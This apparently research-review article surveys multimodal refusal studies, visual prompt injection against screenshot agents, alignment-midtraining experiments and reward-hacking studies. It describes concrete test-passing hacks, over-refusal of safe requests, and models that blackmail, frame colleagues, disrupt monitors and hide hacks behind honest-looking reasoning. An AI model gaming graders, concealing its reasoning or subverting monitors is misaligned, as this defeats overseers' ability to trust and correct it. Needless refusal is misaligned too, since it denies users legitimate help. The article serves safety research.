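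The blank image also reduced harmful answers. On a matching set of 100 harmful requests, Claude's fell from 18 to zero, and the other three models each gave one to six fewer. The trade still looks poor because harmful requests are rare. If 1% of such borderline requests are harmful, Claude would wrongly refuse about 280 harmless ones for each harmful answer prevented (0.99 × 0.51 ÷ (0.01 × 0.18)).

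Open models reacted differently from one another. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 28 to 32 percentage points more of the harmless questions, much like the closed models, although the researchers ran it themselves with no external filter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B showed no significant change. In Pixtral 12B, the blank image raised the rate of harmful answers from 48% to 81%. A researcher who tested only Qwen3-VL-8B would have predicted Claude's behaviour fairly well, while one who tested only Pixtral would have predicted the opposite. Zhang, Feng and colleagues could not have predicted from a model's type or licence how it would react.

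Speech models show a similar effect. In *RedVox* (2026), adding silence or noise to a harmful written request raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 20 points in Voxtral, Mistral's open speech model. Spoken requests were the most dangerous overall, with 10–44% of answers unsafe or controversial. A test that compares text with pictures or speech therefore needs a third condition with an empty attachment, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of the attachment itself.

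### What visual training does to plain text

Adding vision to a language model can weaken its refusals even when the user sends only text. *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 harmful written requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to compare text models with the vision models built from them.

| Text model | Harmful answers | Visual descendant | Harmful answers |
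|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 15.9% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.9% | LLaVA-OneVision | 34.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.9% | LLaVA-Video | 36.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.6% | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 1.5% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 11.2% |

Four of the five descendants were less safe, but the comparison reflects everything the developers changed between each original model and its descendant, which may include new safety training as well as training on images. New safety training could explain why Qwen2-VL-7B improved. The 72-billion-parameter version got worse, so the direction of the effect differed by size within the same model family.

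A text-only test can also miss damage from training on pictures. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on a narrow set of harmful picture data. An AI judge then gave it a misalignment score of 41 on text questions and 71 on questions with pictures. The original model scored close to zero.

### Teaching refusals across forms

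Pan and colleagues directly measured how well safety training on text carries over to other kinds of input. They trained copies of MiniCPM-o 2.6 on either a text-only safety dataset or one with pictures and text, using DPO, a preference-training method also used to train Olmo 3. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful answers, then the percentage of refusals.

| Form of the request | Original | After text-only training | After picture-and-text training |
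|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 / 67 | 6 / 77 | 6 / 76 |
| Picture and text | 62 / 28 | 40 / 39 | 16 / 54 |
| Speech and text | 50 / 39 | 27 / 53 | 17 / 55 |
| Picture, speech and text | 61 / 18 | 40 / 36 | 20 / 52 |

Text-only training improved safety on every form of input, so what it taught carried over beyond text. Training that included pictures worked equally well on text and much better on the other forms, including speech, which neither dataset contained. However, the two datasets differ in more than their pictures, and a second text-only dataset cut harmful answers to pictures by only 12 points, compared with 22 for the first.

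*MMAligner*, the defence that Zhang, Li and colleagues built on their finding about the refusal boundary, trains a model to move its internal vectors for harmful picture requests back across the boundary it learned from text. A firm lower limit ensures they cross, a softer upper limit keeps them from moving too far, and another constraint keeps harmless requests where they were. Refusals of harmful picture requests rose to 99% on average across the four open models, while general usefulness fell by less than 2%. The method needs access to weights, so outsiders cannot try it on GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3 Flash, where the same researchers measured a similar gap.

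Safety training with images can make a model overcautious. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested models trained on VLGuard, a widely used set of safety examples with images, and found that one refused nearly half of a set of safe requests when they came with a blank white image. Safety training on text alone reduced general performance by about 1%, compared with as much as 17% for VLGuard. Pan and colleagues found that VLGuard lowered MiniCPM-o's score by only about one point, but they measured side effects with a general test of understanding, which would not show how often the model refuses harmless requests.

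### Agents that read screenshots

A computer-use agent receives a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and then receives the next screenshot. In a text prompt, a developer can put the user's instruction and a retrieved web page in separately marked parts and train the model to treat the page as data. A screenshot has no such markers, so the site's legitimate directions, the user's own document and a command planted by a stranger all arrive through the same encoder with nothing to separate them. The agent can't ignore all on-screen directions, because it has to follow some of them to do its job.

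*VPI-Bench* (2025) tested AI agents on 306 cases across five platforms, using web pages that contained planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in up to 51% of cases against computer-use agents and up to 100% against agents that work only in a browser. Existing defences gave limited protection. These are the worst results for agents from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence of the typical success rate or of how current agents would perform.

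The newer benchmark *SEAM* (2026) covers 11 models, from the open UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-32B to Claude Opus 5.5. On each turn, most of them receive a screenshot with numbered tags, the page's address and a written list of the tagged elements, so they can apply safety behavior learned on text. UI-TARS and OpenCUA, which their developers trained to act on pixels, receive only the plain screenshot. If they behave worse than Claude, the difference could come from the input as well as the model.

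Agents that work from screenshots also differ from text agents in what they remember. In *SEAM*'s set-up, the agent keeps its full text history but only the two previous screenshots and none of its earlier reasoning. It therefore loses a warning that appeared four screens ago unless it mentioned the warning in a reply or the environment's text feedback recorded it. This loss can happen in a short task, well before the dilution that affects long agent sessions.

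## Alignment documents before reinforcement learning: an open-model result in a production-style pipeline

People have written a great deal about AI systems that deceive their makers, and a language model trained on that writing may learn to behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on small models in *Alignment Pretraining* and found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs made the models choose better actions. OpenAI then put some of the same documents into a training pipeline modelled on its own. The effect persisted on the original test questions, but in chats and agent tasks it mostly made no difference whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly.

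### What the small models read

A base model learns from texts about AIs facing shutdown how likely such an AI is to resist. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, those expectations may influence what it writes. If they lead it to misbehave, researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice and colleagues trained dense models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Each model cost about $35,000, cheap enough to train several that differ mainly in their training data about AI.

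The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. For each of 2,671 questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, such as news reports, research papers and science fiction. The AI takes the aligned action in the positive documents and the misaligned one in the negative documents, and the text also explains why it avoided the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook chapters and had no matching documents.

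The table shows the percentage of aligned answers to the questions with matching documents. The documents made up about 1% of the training data in the stages where the researchers added them.

| Stage tested | Documents added | No documents | Positive documents | Negative documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 55% | 91% | 49% |
| Base model | In midtraining only | 55% | 94% | 33% |
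| After post-training | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 65% | 87% | 73% |
| After post-training | In midtraining only | 65% | 76% | 55% |

The last row is closest to what OpenAI tried later. On the textbook questions, the corresponding scores were 71% without documents, 78% with positive documents and 62% with negative ones. OpenAI rounds these to about 75% aligned answers after positive documents and 60% after negative ones.

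Post-training followed the Olmo 3 recipe, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then DPO, but no reinforcement learning. It reduced the gap between positive and negative midtraining from 61 points to 20, removing two-thirds of the effect on these questions even though it was lighter than the training a frontier system receives. The fine-tuning included safety examples, but most were about refusing harmful requests, whereas the questions covered topics such as deception and power-seeking.

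### OpenAI's three runs

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes experiments on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI gives no parameter count. The researchers made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 of the positive documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same quantity of negative documents, and the third on neither.

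All three models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The finished models scored about the same on science and competitive programming tests, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain differences in their behaviour.

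OpenAI also added the documents differently, training on them alone, while Tice and colleagues had spread them through a much larger midtraining mix. In the small models, training on the documents in a short, concentrated phase at the end of base training had a larger effect on the base model than spreading the same amount through midtraining. OpenAI's method therefore doesn't look like an obvious disadvantage.

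### From the original questions to agent tasks

On the original questions, the model trained on positive documents scored best and the one trained on negative documents scored worst, as expected. The gaps between the three models were smaller than in the small models, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The order stayed the same throughout reinforcement learning. Scores stayed level or fell slightly in the positive and no-document runs, but rose and then fell in the negative run.

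The smaller gaps do not necessarily mean that the documents had less influence, because all three of OpenAI's models scored much higher than the small ones. Near the top of a scale, odds are a fairer measure than percentage-point gaps. In the small models, the odds of an aligned answer were 3.1 to 1 after positive midtraining (76% against 24%) and 1.2 to 1 after negative midtraining, a ratio of about 2.5. If a stronger model gave 93% aligned answers after negative documents, its odds would be 13 to 1. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 33 to 1, or 97%, so the same influence would produce a gap of 4 points instead of 20.

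The seven chat evaluations were further from the documents. They covered compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations selected from real ChatGPT traffic, difficult ethical trade-offs, emergent misalignment, blackmail, the removal of safety checks, and questions about the model's own goals. The positive and negative models scored about the same on five of them. The positive model did better on blackmail, and the negative model did better on the ethical trade-offs. Both did at least as well as the model with no extra documents on every test, and much better on those two.

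The agentic evaluations tested whether a model would secretly break rules or underperform while working on a task, and whether it would cheat on coding problems with no honest solution. Of the three models, the positive model did best on the tests for falsifying logs and colluding with another agent, and worst on a task that involved checking long documents. The models' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

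OpenAI describes these as early negative results, which seems fair for agent tasks but less so for chat, where the documents often helped. However, the chat results did not support the idea that a model copies the behaviour it reads about.

### Why negative documents might help

Surprisingly, training on documents about badly behaved AIs had also improved the small models. Including these documents throughout pretraining lowered the base model's score from 55% to 49%, but after post-training the same model gave 73% aligned answers, compared with 65% for the model trained without added documents.

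A simple calculation separates the two ways in which the documents could act. Let b be the score without documents, s the part of the effect that both kinds of document share, and c the part that depends on how the AI in them behaves:

positive = b + s + c, and negative = b + s − c.

c is half the difference between the positive and negative scores, and s is their average minus b. For the post-trained small models with documents in midtraining only, c is 10 points and s is less than one. With documents throughout, c is 7 points and s is 15. In OpenAI's chat tests, s was positive and c was usually close to zero. In the agentic tests, neither was clearly different from zero on average.

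The 15-point improvement is uncertain for two reasons. It comes from single training runs, and the small model without documents was the most inclined to choose an answer by its position. This habit pulls a score towards 50% because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so part of the improvement may come from choosing by position less often. Even so, a large shared effect appeared in a dense 6.9-billion-parameter model with no reinforcement learning, so it can't depend on OpenAI's scale or on RLVR.

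OpenAI suggests that the documents make alignment failures more salient to the model. Positive and negative documents describe the same dilemmas and discuss both options, so either kind could teach a model to recognise when it faces such a choice without giving it a good or bad character. OpenAI hypothesises that such a model then learns good behaviour from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own result, which is that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

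This explanation is incomplete in OpenAI's case, because the reinforcement learning contained no safety training. Scores on six of the seven chat tests still rose during it, and it isn't clear why training on mathematics and coding tasks made the models behave better. Perhaps recognizing the dilemma is enough, and the model then acts as it has already learned a helpful assistant would. A good test would use documents that describe the same dilemmas but stop before the AI decides. If the dilemma's salience explains the shared effect, these documents should work about as well as those that include the decision.

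OpenAI's comparison also does not rule out more mundane explanations. The third model skipped the extra training, so some of the shared effect could come from training on 340 million more tokens of synthetic text, whatever its subject. A model trained on the same quantity of documents about something else would have tested this. The documents may also have taught the models to recognise tests (evaluation awareness), which OpenAI says it did not control for.

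One of the dataset's creators replied online and largely accepted the salience explanation, but read the results more hopefully. The creator pointed out that the effect on the multiple-choice questions had lasted through as much RLVR as o4-mini received, that the documents had not reduced ability, and that both kinds of document had improved scores on some of the scheming tests closest to their subject matter. The creator also said the team had put the dataset together in about three days to answer a narrow question. That is a reasonable defence of the general method, but it doesn't change the result for this dataset, which had looked so effective on the small models.

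OpenAI lists similar limits. The researchers tried one kind of document at one point in training. They think 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents' effect might last better if they were added earlier.

### Scale, reinforcement learning or harder tests?

The two studies differ in model size, reinforcement learning and test difficulty, and only the small models had safety training. OpenAI's design does not fully separate the effects of these differences, but the evidence points most strongly to the tests as the reason for the different results. All three groups of tests used the same finished models, so scale and reinforcement learning were constant, yet the content of the documents mattered on the multiple-choice questions and mostly didn't in the chats.

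The small models already showed some of this. Most of the documents' effect on personality tests disappeared after post-training. Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned, regardless of which documents they had been trained on. However, models of this size can't do agent tasks well enough to be tested on them. The original effect may never have extended to agents, in which case OpenAI's pipeline didn't erase it.

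Experiments with an invented task help explain why a model can answer well and still act badly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign crews to trading voyages. Some models were first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. Both kinds were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the two principles lead to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter text followed the charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on the cheapest-crew text chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

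Midtraining clearly succeeded there, but the result was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its responses still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. OpenAI's multiple-choice questions may likewise measure what a model has learned about good behaviour more than what it will do during a task.

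Baines and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning more directly, using Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an MoE model from Google. The experiment needed a model that could reason reliably, so they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to Google's finished model:

W_new = W_finished + (W_midtrained − W_base).

They then taught copies of this model the crew task in different ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% over a control model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8%. This is better evidence that reinforcement learning weakens the effect than anything in OpenAI's study, since the model and documents were the same and only the later training changed. But when the model could reason before answering, which is closer to how o4-mini works, the documents gave a moderate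 benefit before reinforcement learning, and 256 steps of training reduced that benefit only slightly. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, then chose the cheapest crew. The reinforcement learning here was also on the crew task itself, whereas OpenAI's was on unrelated mathematics and code.

Scale is the weakest candidate explanation because, if size mattered, it made the documents more effective. In the same experiments, the documents steered models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters but had no effect on one with 4 billion. For two rules that appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples, reading the documents raised compliance from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 53% in the largest.

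A related method gave less consistent results across model sizes. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues, a team that includes researchers from both earlier studies, trained models on documents saying that AIs may misbehave only when a special marker is present. They then fine-tuned the models on risky advice with the marker and tested them without it. In a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, broad misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. The result did not carry over reliably to the 30-billion- and 550-billion-parameter models in the same family. Because the method was unreliable at both a smaller and a larger size, the results don't suggest a trend with size, and the researchers attribute the inconsistency to sensitivity to the training settings. A single run at one size, such as each of OpenAI's three, could miss an effect for the same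 reason.

OpenAI tested documents without safety training, which made the cause of any effect easier to identify but may have removed the stage that documents need in order to work. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents that explain a set of principles, and then on conversations that apply them. The rate of harmful actions in agent tasks fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced the rate nearly as much. The benefit could still be small in a frontier pipeline, because adding documents no longer gave one of the Qwen models an advantage once it had enough fine-tuning examples with written reasoning.

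Different documents can also change how a stronger model acts. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic report that training on documents about the principles written for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut Claude's blackmail rate in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. Further reinforcement learning did not undo the gains from this kind of training. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which OpenAI's positive documents beat its negative ones, so the two companies' results conflict less than they appear to. As few as 14 million tokens of stories improved Claude significantly, which makes it less likely that OpenAI used too little text.

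Tice and colleagues found that, in small models, fiction about kind and reliable AI characters worked much less well than documents written around the test questions. They suggest that a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be unable to apply a lesson from an everyday story to a high-stakes decision. The two studies used different stories, so the comparison is loose. But a laboratory that chose its documents by their results on the small models would have kept the set written around the test questions, which did little for OpenAI's agents, and dropped stories, the kind of document that helped Claude.

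Two further experiments would narrow the question considerably. One is to put the 6.9-billion-parameter models through RLVR and ask them the original questions again, which would show what reinforcement learning does at a fixed size. A university could run this experiment, since the models and documents are public. The other is to repeat OpenAI's three runs with ordinary safety training included, which would require a company with a pipeline like OpenAI's.

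## Reward hacking and broad misalignment: one experiment on three training stacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that after a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it began to fake good behaviour, sabotage safety research and cooperate with hackers. Two outside teams then tried similar training on open models. Most of their models learned to cheat, but one team found broad misalignment only in some models and tests, and the other found almost none.

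Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Emergent misalignment means bad behaviour across many situations that appears after training on one narrow kind. Researchers first showed it with supervised fine-tuning, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). After training on code with undisclosed security holes, GPT-4o praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, or 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Someone had to write those bad examples, but in Anthropic's experiment the model produced its own during reinforcement learning, which could happen at any laboratory whose graders have loopholes.

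### Anthropic's experiment

MacDiarmid and colleagues described the experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The model submits code, a test program runs it and compares the outputs with the right answers, and a pass earns the reward. Three hacks let wrong code pass:

- The code ends the whole test run early with the signal for success, before any comparison takes place.
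- The code returns an object that counts as equal to anything.
- The model adds a settings file that makes the test program report failures as passes.

The researchers started from a pretrained model and gave it information about the hacks in one of two ways. In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the hacks. In the document setting, the researchers midtrained the model on invented articles and papers about the hacks (synthetic document fine-tuning), and the prompt did not mention them. In both settings, they then trained the model with reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Claude's development.

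The model learned to hack pervasively, and misalignment rose sharply at the point where it did. CyberScoop quotes the researchers' list of what followed, which includes framing colleagues and reasoning about harmful goals as well as the behaviours above. They used six standard evaluations:

| Evaluation | What the model faces |
|---|---|
| Goals | Questions about what it wants |
| Betley questions | Open-ended questions from the first work on emergent misalignment |
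| Alignment questions | Questions on subjects such as self-preservation and autonomy |
| Monitor Disruption | A company is about to install a system that detects misalignment, and the model could stop it, for example by blackmail |
| Frame Colleague | The model would gain influence if a human colleague were caught breaking the rules, and it could invent the evidence |
| Exfil Offer | A coded offer to help it escape its developer's control |

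Accounts of the study describe the misalignment as strong and consistent across the evaluations. The 70% in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* refers to hidden intent, so it can't be compared with the averages below.

Three remedies worked at least in part. Two of the three were preventing the hacking itself and ordinary safety training with human feedback. The safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests.

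The third remedy, inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75–90%. The researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked, but it was no longer breaking a rule, so training was less likely to teach it to associate success with being a bad assistant. According to The Decoder, strict prompts against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely. Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting when training Claude.

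### The UK reproduction

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to know whether the result depended on Anthropic's private training methods. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom reported a reproduction in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used four open models: the dense Olmo 3 7B and 32B, and OpenAI's MoE reasoning models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B.

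The tasks were competitive programming problems hard enough that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. All three hacks worked. In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the document setting, the models trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents and then on ordinary instruction data before reinforcement learning.

All four models learned to hack in most prompted runs. The table shows the most misaligned prompted runs and every document run that learned to hack. β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its reference copy.

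| Run | Betley questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Reported overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompted, β = 0 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, prompted, β = 0.02 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted, β = 0 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 32B, prompted, β = 0 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% | 6.4% |
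| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |

In the worst run, Frame Colleague accounts for 65 of the 77 points in the overall score. The model was willing to invent evidence against a colleague in most trials but rarely gave misaligned answers to general questions. One Olmo 32B run in a separate comparison of prompt wordings reached 8.6%, almost all of it from Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption.

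The overall scores are lower than the actual average rates. Golechha and colleagues dropped the Goals evaluation, because open models often reply that they have no goals, and the Exfil Offer evaluation, because most open models could not decipher it. But each overall score is the sum of the four remaining rates divided by six. Dividing by four gives 6.0–9.6% for the prompted runs in the table and 8.6–19.3% for the document runs. These averages are still modest, and the rates are still uneven across evaluations.

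To check whether hacking caused the misalignment, the team repeated the reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. Most prompted models showed more misalignment than this no-hack baseline on Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption, although GPT-OSS 120B barely differed. With documents, Olmo 32B's overall rise was statistically significant. Olmo 7B had the highest scores, but its baseline had also drifted towards misalignment, so its overall rise was less clear. On Frame Colleague alone, both models' rises were statistically significant.

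In reply to a reader, the team said that the prompted Olmo 7B model did not learn to hack when trained without a KL penalty. But that run has 18% on Frame Colleague, the same as the run with a penalty. If the reply is right, hacking can't explain the 18% in the run without a penalty, and may not explain it in the other.

The documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, also raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. Golechha and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's report that documents alone did not raise misalignment. But as Jose and Stastny (2026) read that result in *Shallow Beliefs*, Anthropic avoided an initial rise only with one particular set of documents, diluted to 1% of the training text. The AISI documents were undiluted, so the two results may not conflict.

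Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from documents alone. The documents had taught the models about the hacks, but reinforcement learning can only reward a hack after the model tries it. When the team accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, both GPT-OSS models learned to hack. Olmo 7B reached 14.8% overall in that setting, while GPT-OSS 120B's misalignment score fell significantly.

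This failure seems to depend on the model and the set-up. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach the same three hacks to four dense models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all four began to hack during reinforcement learning. In supervised experiments, GPT-OSS picked up hacking more readily than Qwen. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B on 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on 13 others. Both models used about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

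Some of the gap between Olmo and Anthropic's model may come from the scoring. The original judges marked gibberish and confusion from open models as misaligned, so the AISI team used a single strict judge that flagged only clear bad intent. The team also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on the insecure code that had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, which raised Olmo's overall misalignment score by only about 4 points. Olmo may therefore show little misalignment on these tests whatever the cause.

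### Hacking behind honest-looking reasoning

The KL penalty had an unexpected side effect on the Olmo models' written reasoning. With the penalty's coefficient β at 0.02, the models learned to hack while describing an honest attempt at the problem in their reasoning. With β at zero, they discussed the hack more often.

The penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the code. In effect, each response receives

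reward − β · Σ log(π(t) / π_ref(t)), summed over its tokens t,

where π(t) is the probability that the model in training gives to a token and π_ref(t) is the reference copy's probability. The reference copy rarely writes out plans to cheat, so such reasoning is costly. Suppose the sum is 50 for a response that plans a hack openly and 20 for one that reasons normally and then hacks anyway. If both earn a reward of 4 for passing the tests, the open response is worth 3.0 and the concealed one 3.6. Training then favours concealment, although nobody asked for it.

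This can only work if the model doesn't need its reasoning to find the hack. Three hacks work on every problem, so the model can memorise one. A reader removed the reasoning from 20 samples of a released checkpoint, and the model still hacked in all of them.

The same team then repeated the comparison with three random starting points for Olmo 32B, and the penalty made the reasoning less faithful each time. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the problem. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning did not match the code made the reasoning more faithful, but it puts direct training pressure on the text a monitor would read.

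The runs with faithful reasoning were also more misaligned. Perhaps a model that repeatedly writes about cheating before it cheats learns a more general lesson than one that repeats a memorised trick. But the models that concealed their hacks could also have concealed some of their misalignment from the tests. Either way, a KL penalty could change both the reasoning and the apparent result of an experiment like Anthropic's. It is not publicly known whether the leading closed laboratories use one.

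Misleading reasoning about hacks also occurs in models other than Olmo. In the small models that Hu and colleagues trained on documents, the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks in the two Qwen models and nearly all of them in Llama and Gemma.

### Frequent hacking, almost no broad misalignment

A third team, in the MATS fellowship for AI safety researchers, trained two large MoE reasoning models, GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (an earlier version of Kimi K2.6). The team used only reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, and gave the models no documents or hints about the hacks.

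They also wanted hacks that a model could not memorise, so their environments included existing software-engineering tasks and new ones with many different loopholes. GPT-OSS sometimes found shortcuts in these too. In one environment, it replaced the computer's command-line program with a dummy that always signalled success, so every test passed.

Both models began to reward hack frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, while Kimi never announced that it would cheat. The hacking carried over to some new environments. In one, a model that was supposed to speed up parallel calculations computed the answers before the timer started. The hacking did not carry over to others, where the models tried one idea and gave up, or did not look for the file that would have shown them how to cheat.

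Scores on Anthropic's six evaluations stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption both before and after training. An automated audit with many other scenarios also found little or no change. The researchers then tried to cause misalignment. Partway through training, they added a prompt that called hacking profoundly unsafe and forbade it. The hacking rate dropped briefly and recovered, while the misalignment scores stayed flat.

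The same two models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. So they can develop emergent misalignment, but hacking in these environments did not cause it.

| | Anthropic | AISI | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | An unreleased pretrained model | Olmo 7B and 32B; GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Kimi K2.5; GPT-OSS 120B |
| Prior post-training | Little; a short warm start on coding transcripts in the document setting | Instruction tuning only for Olmo; OpenAI's full post-training for GPT-OSS | The developers' full post-training |
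| Documents about hacks | In one setting; prompts in the other | In one setting; prompts in the other; both in an accidental third | None, and no prompts describing the hacks |
| Environments | Real production coding tasks, three hacks | Competitive programming, three hacks | Mostly software engineering, many hacks |
| Outcome | Pervasive hacking; strong misalignment across evaluations | Hacking in most settings; uneven misalignment, mostly in two evaluations | Frequent hacking; almost no broad misalignment |

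### Why the results differ

The size and simplicity of open models do not seem to fully explain why their results differ from Anthropic's. Like many frontier systems, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B are large MoE models trained to reason, yet they showed the least misalignment. Jose and Stastny reproduced Anthropic's main result in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a dense model from Meta.

Their experiment used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and a prompt that described the hacks. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack. It did not rise in models that failed to learn to hack or that trained in a version without loopholes. The hacking models' final scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale that combines Monitor Disruption, Frame Colleague and eight ratings from an automated audit. That scale differs from AISI's, so the scores do not show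 that Llama was several times more misaligned than Olmo.

**Weak training** is a possible explanation for Kimi. The MATS researchers had trouble finding good settings for it and say that their training may have been underpowered. The explanation is less convincing for GPT-OSS, which hacked robustly. A long run is not necessary, since the Llama runs lasted only 24 steps. A longer run may not add much either, because under GRPO, learning stops once every answer in a group hacks successfully and their rewards no longer differ.

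In all three studies that found misalignment, the researchers had told the model about the hacks in documents or prompts, whereas the MATS models had to discover them. Descriptions of the hacks may lead a model to classify its behaviour as cheating and itself as a cheat. Documents are not essential, since prompts were enough in Anthropic's model and in Llama. In the AISI runs, documents were associated with higher scores for Olmo 7B but not for Olmo 32B.

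GPT-OSS 120B is the best test of this idea because two of the teams used it. In the accidental AISI setting, it received both documents and hints and learned to hack, but its misalignment score fell. The lack of documents and hints therefore probably does not explain the MATS result for this model.

**Diversity of hacks.** The AISI team suspected that three easily memorised hacks had taught their models too narrow a lesson, in which case more variety might produce more misalignment. But the MATS environments were more varied and produced less misalignment, and a few simple hacks were enough to produce it in the Llama experiment. The MATS researchers suggest that variety reduces misalignment, because varied environments teach a model separate tricks while a few repeated hacks teach it that it is a cheat. Their study can't settle this, because it changed the model, the hints and the environments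 together. The number of hacks also doesn't explain why AISI's and Anthropic's results differ, since both used the same three.

The **earlier post-training** explanation fits GPT-OSS 120B best, because the model's misalignment stayed low in two very different sets of environments. OpenAI had already finished training it, while Anthropic's model and the Olmo models had received much less post-training. Safety training might have broken the link between hacking at code and being a bad assistant in general, and reinforcement learning may not easily restore it.

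Post-training in itself does not give this protection, because Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had also been post-trained. But neither Llama nor the Olmo versions that AISI used write long reasoning before answering. Extensive reasoning training may make a model less prone to generalise from hacking to other misbehaviour, although GPT-OSS 20B, with 18% on Monitor Disruption, fits this explanation poorly. The effect of safety training may also vary with the tasks. Its direction depends on environment design, according to the full title of *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026).

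Earlier training can also make hacking itself more likely. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that when just 1% of the supervised examples contained hacks, models learned to hack, and the behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning. A developer who distils a model from another model's outputs could include such examples without noticing. This would help explain differences in how readily models hack, but not why models with high hacking rates behaved well elsewhere.

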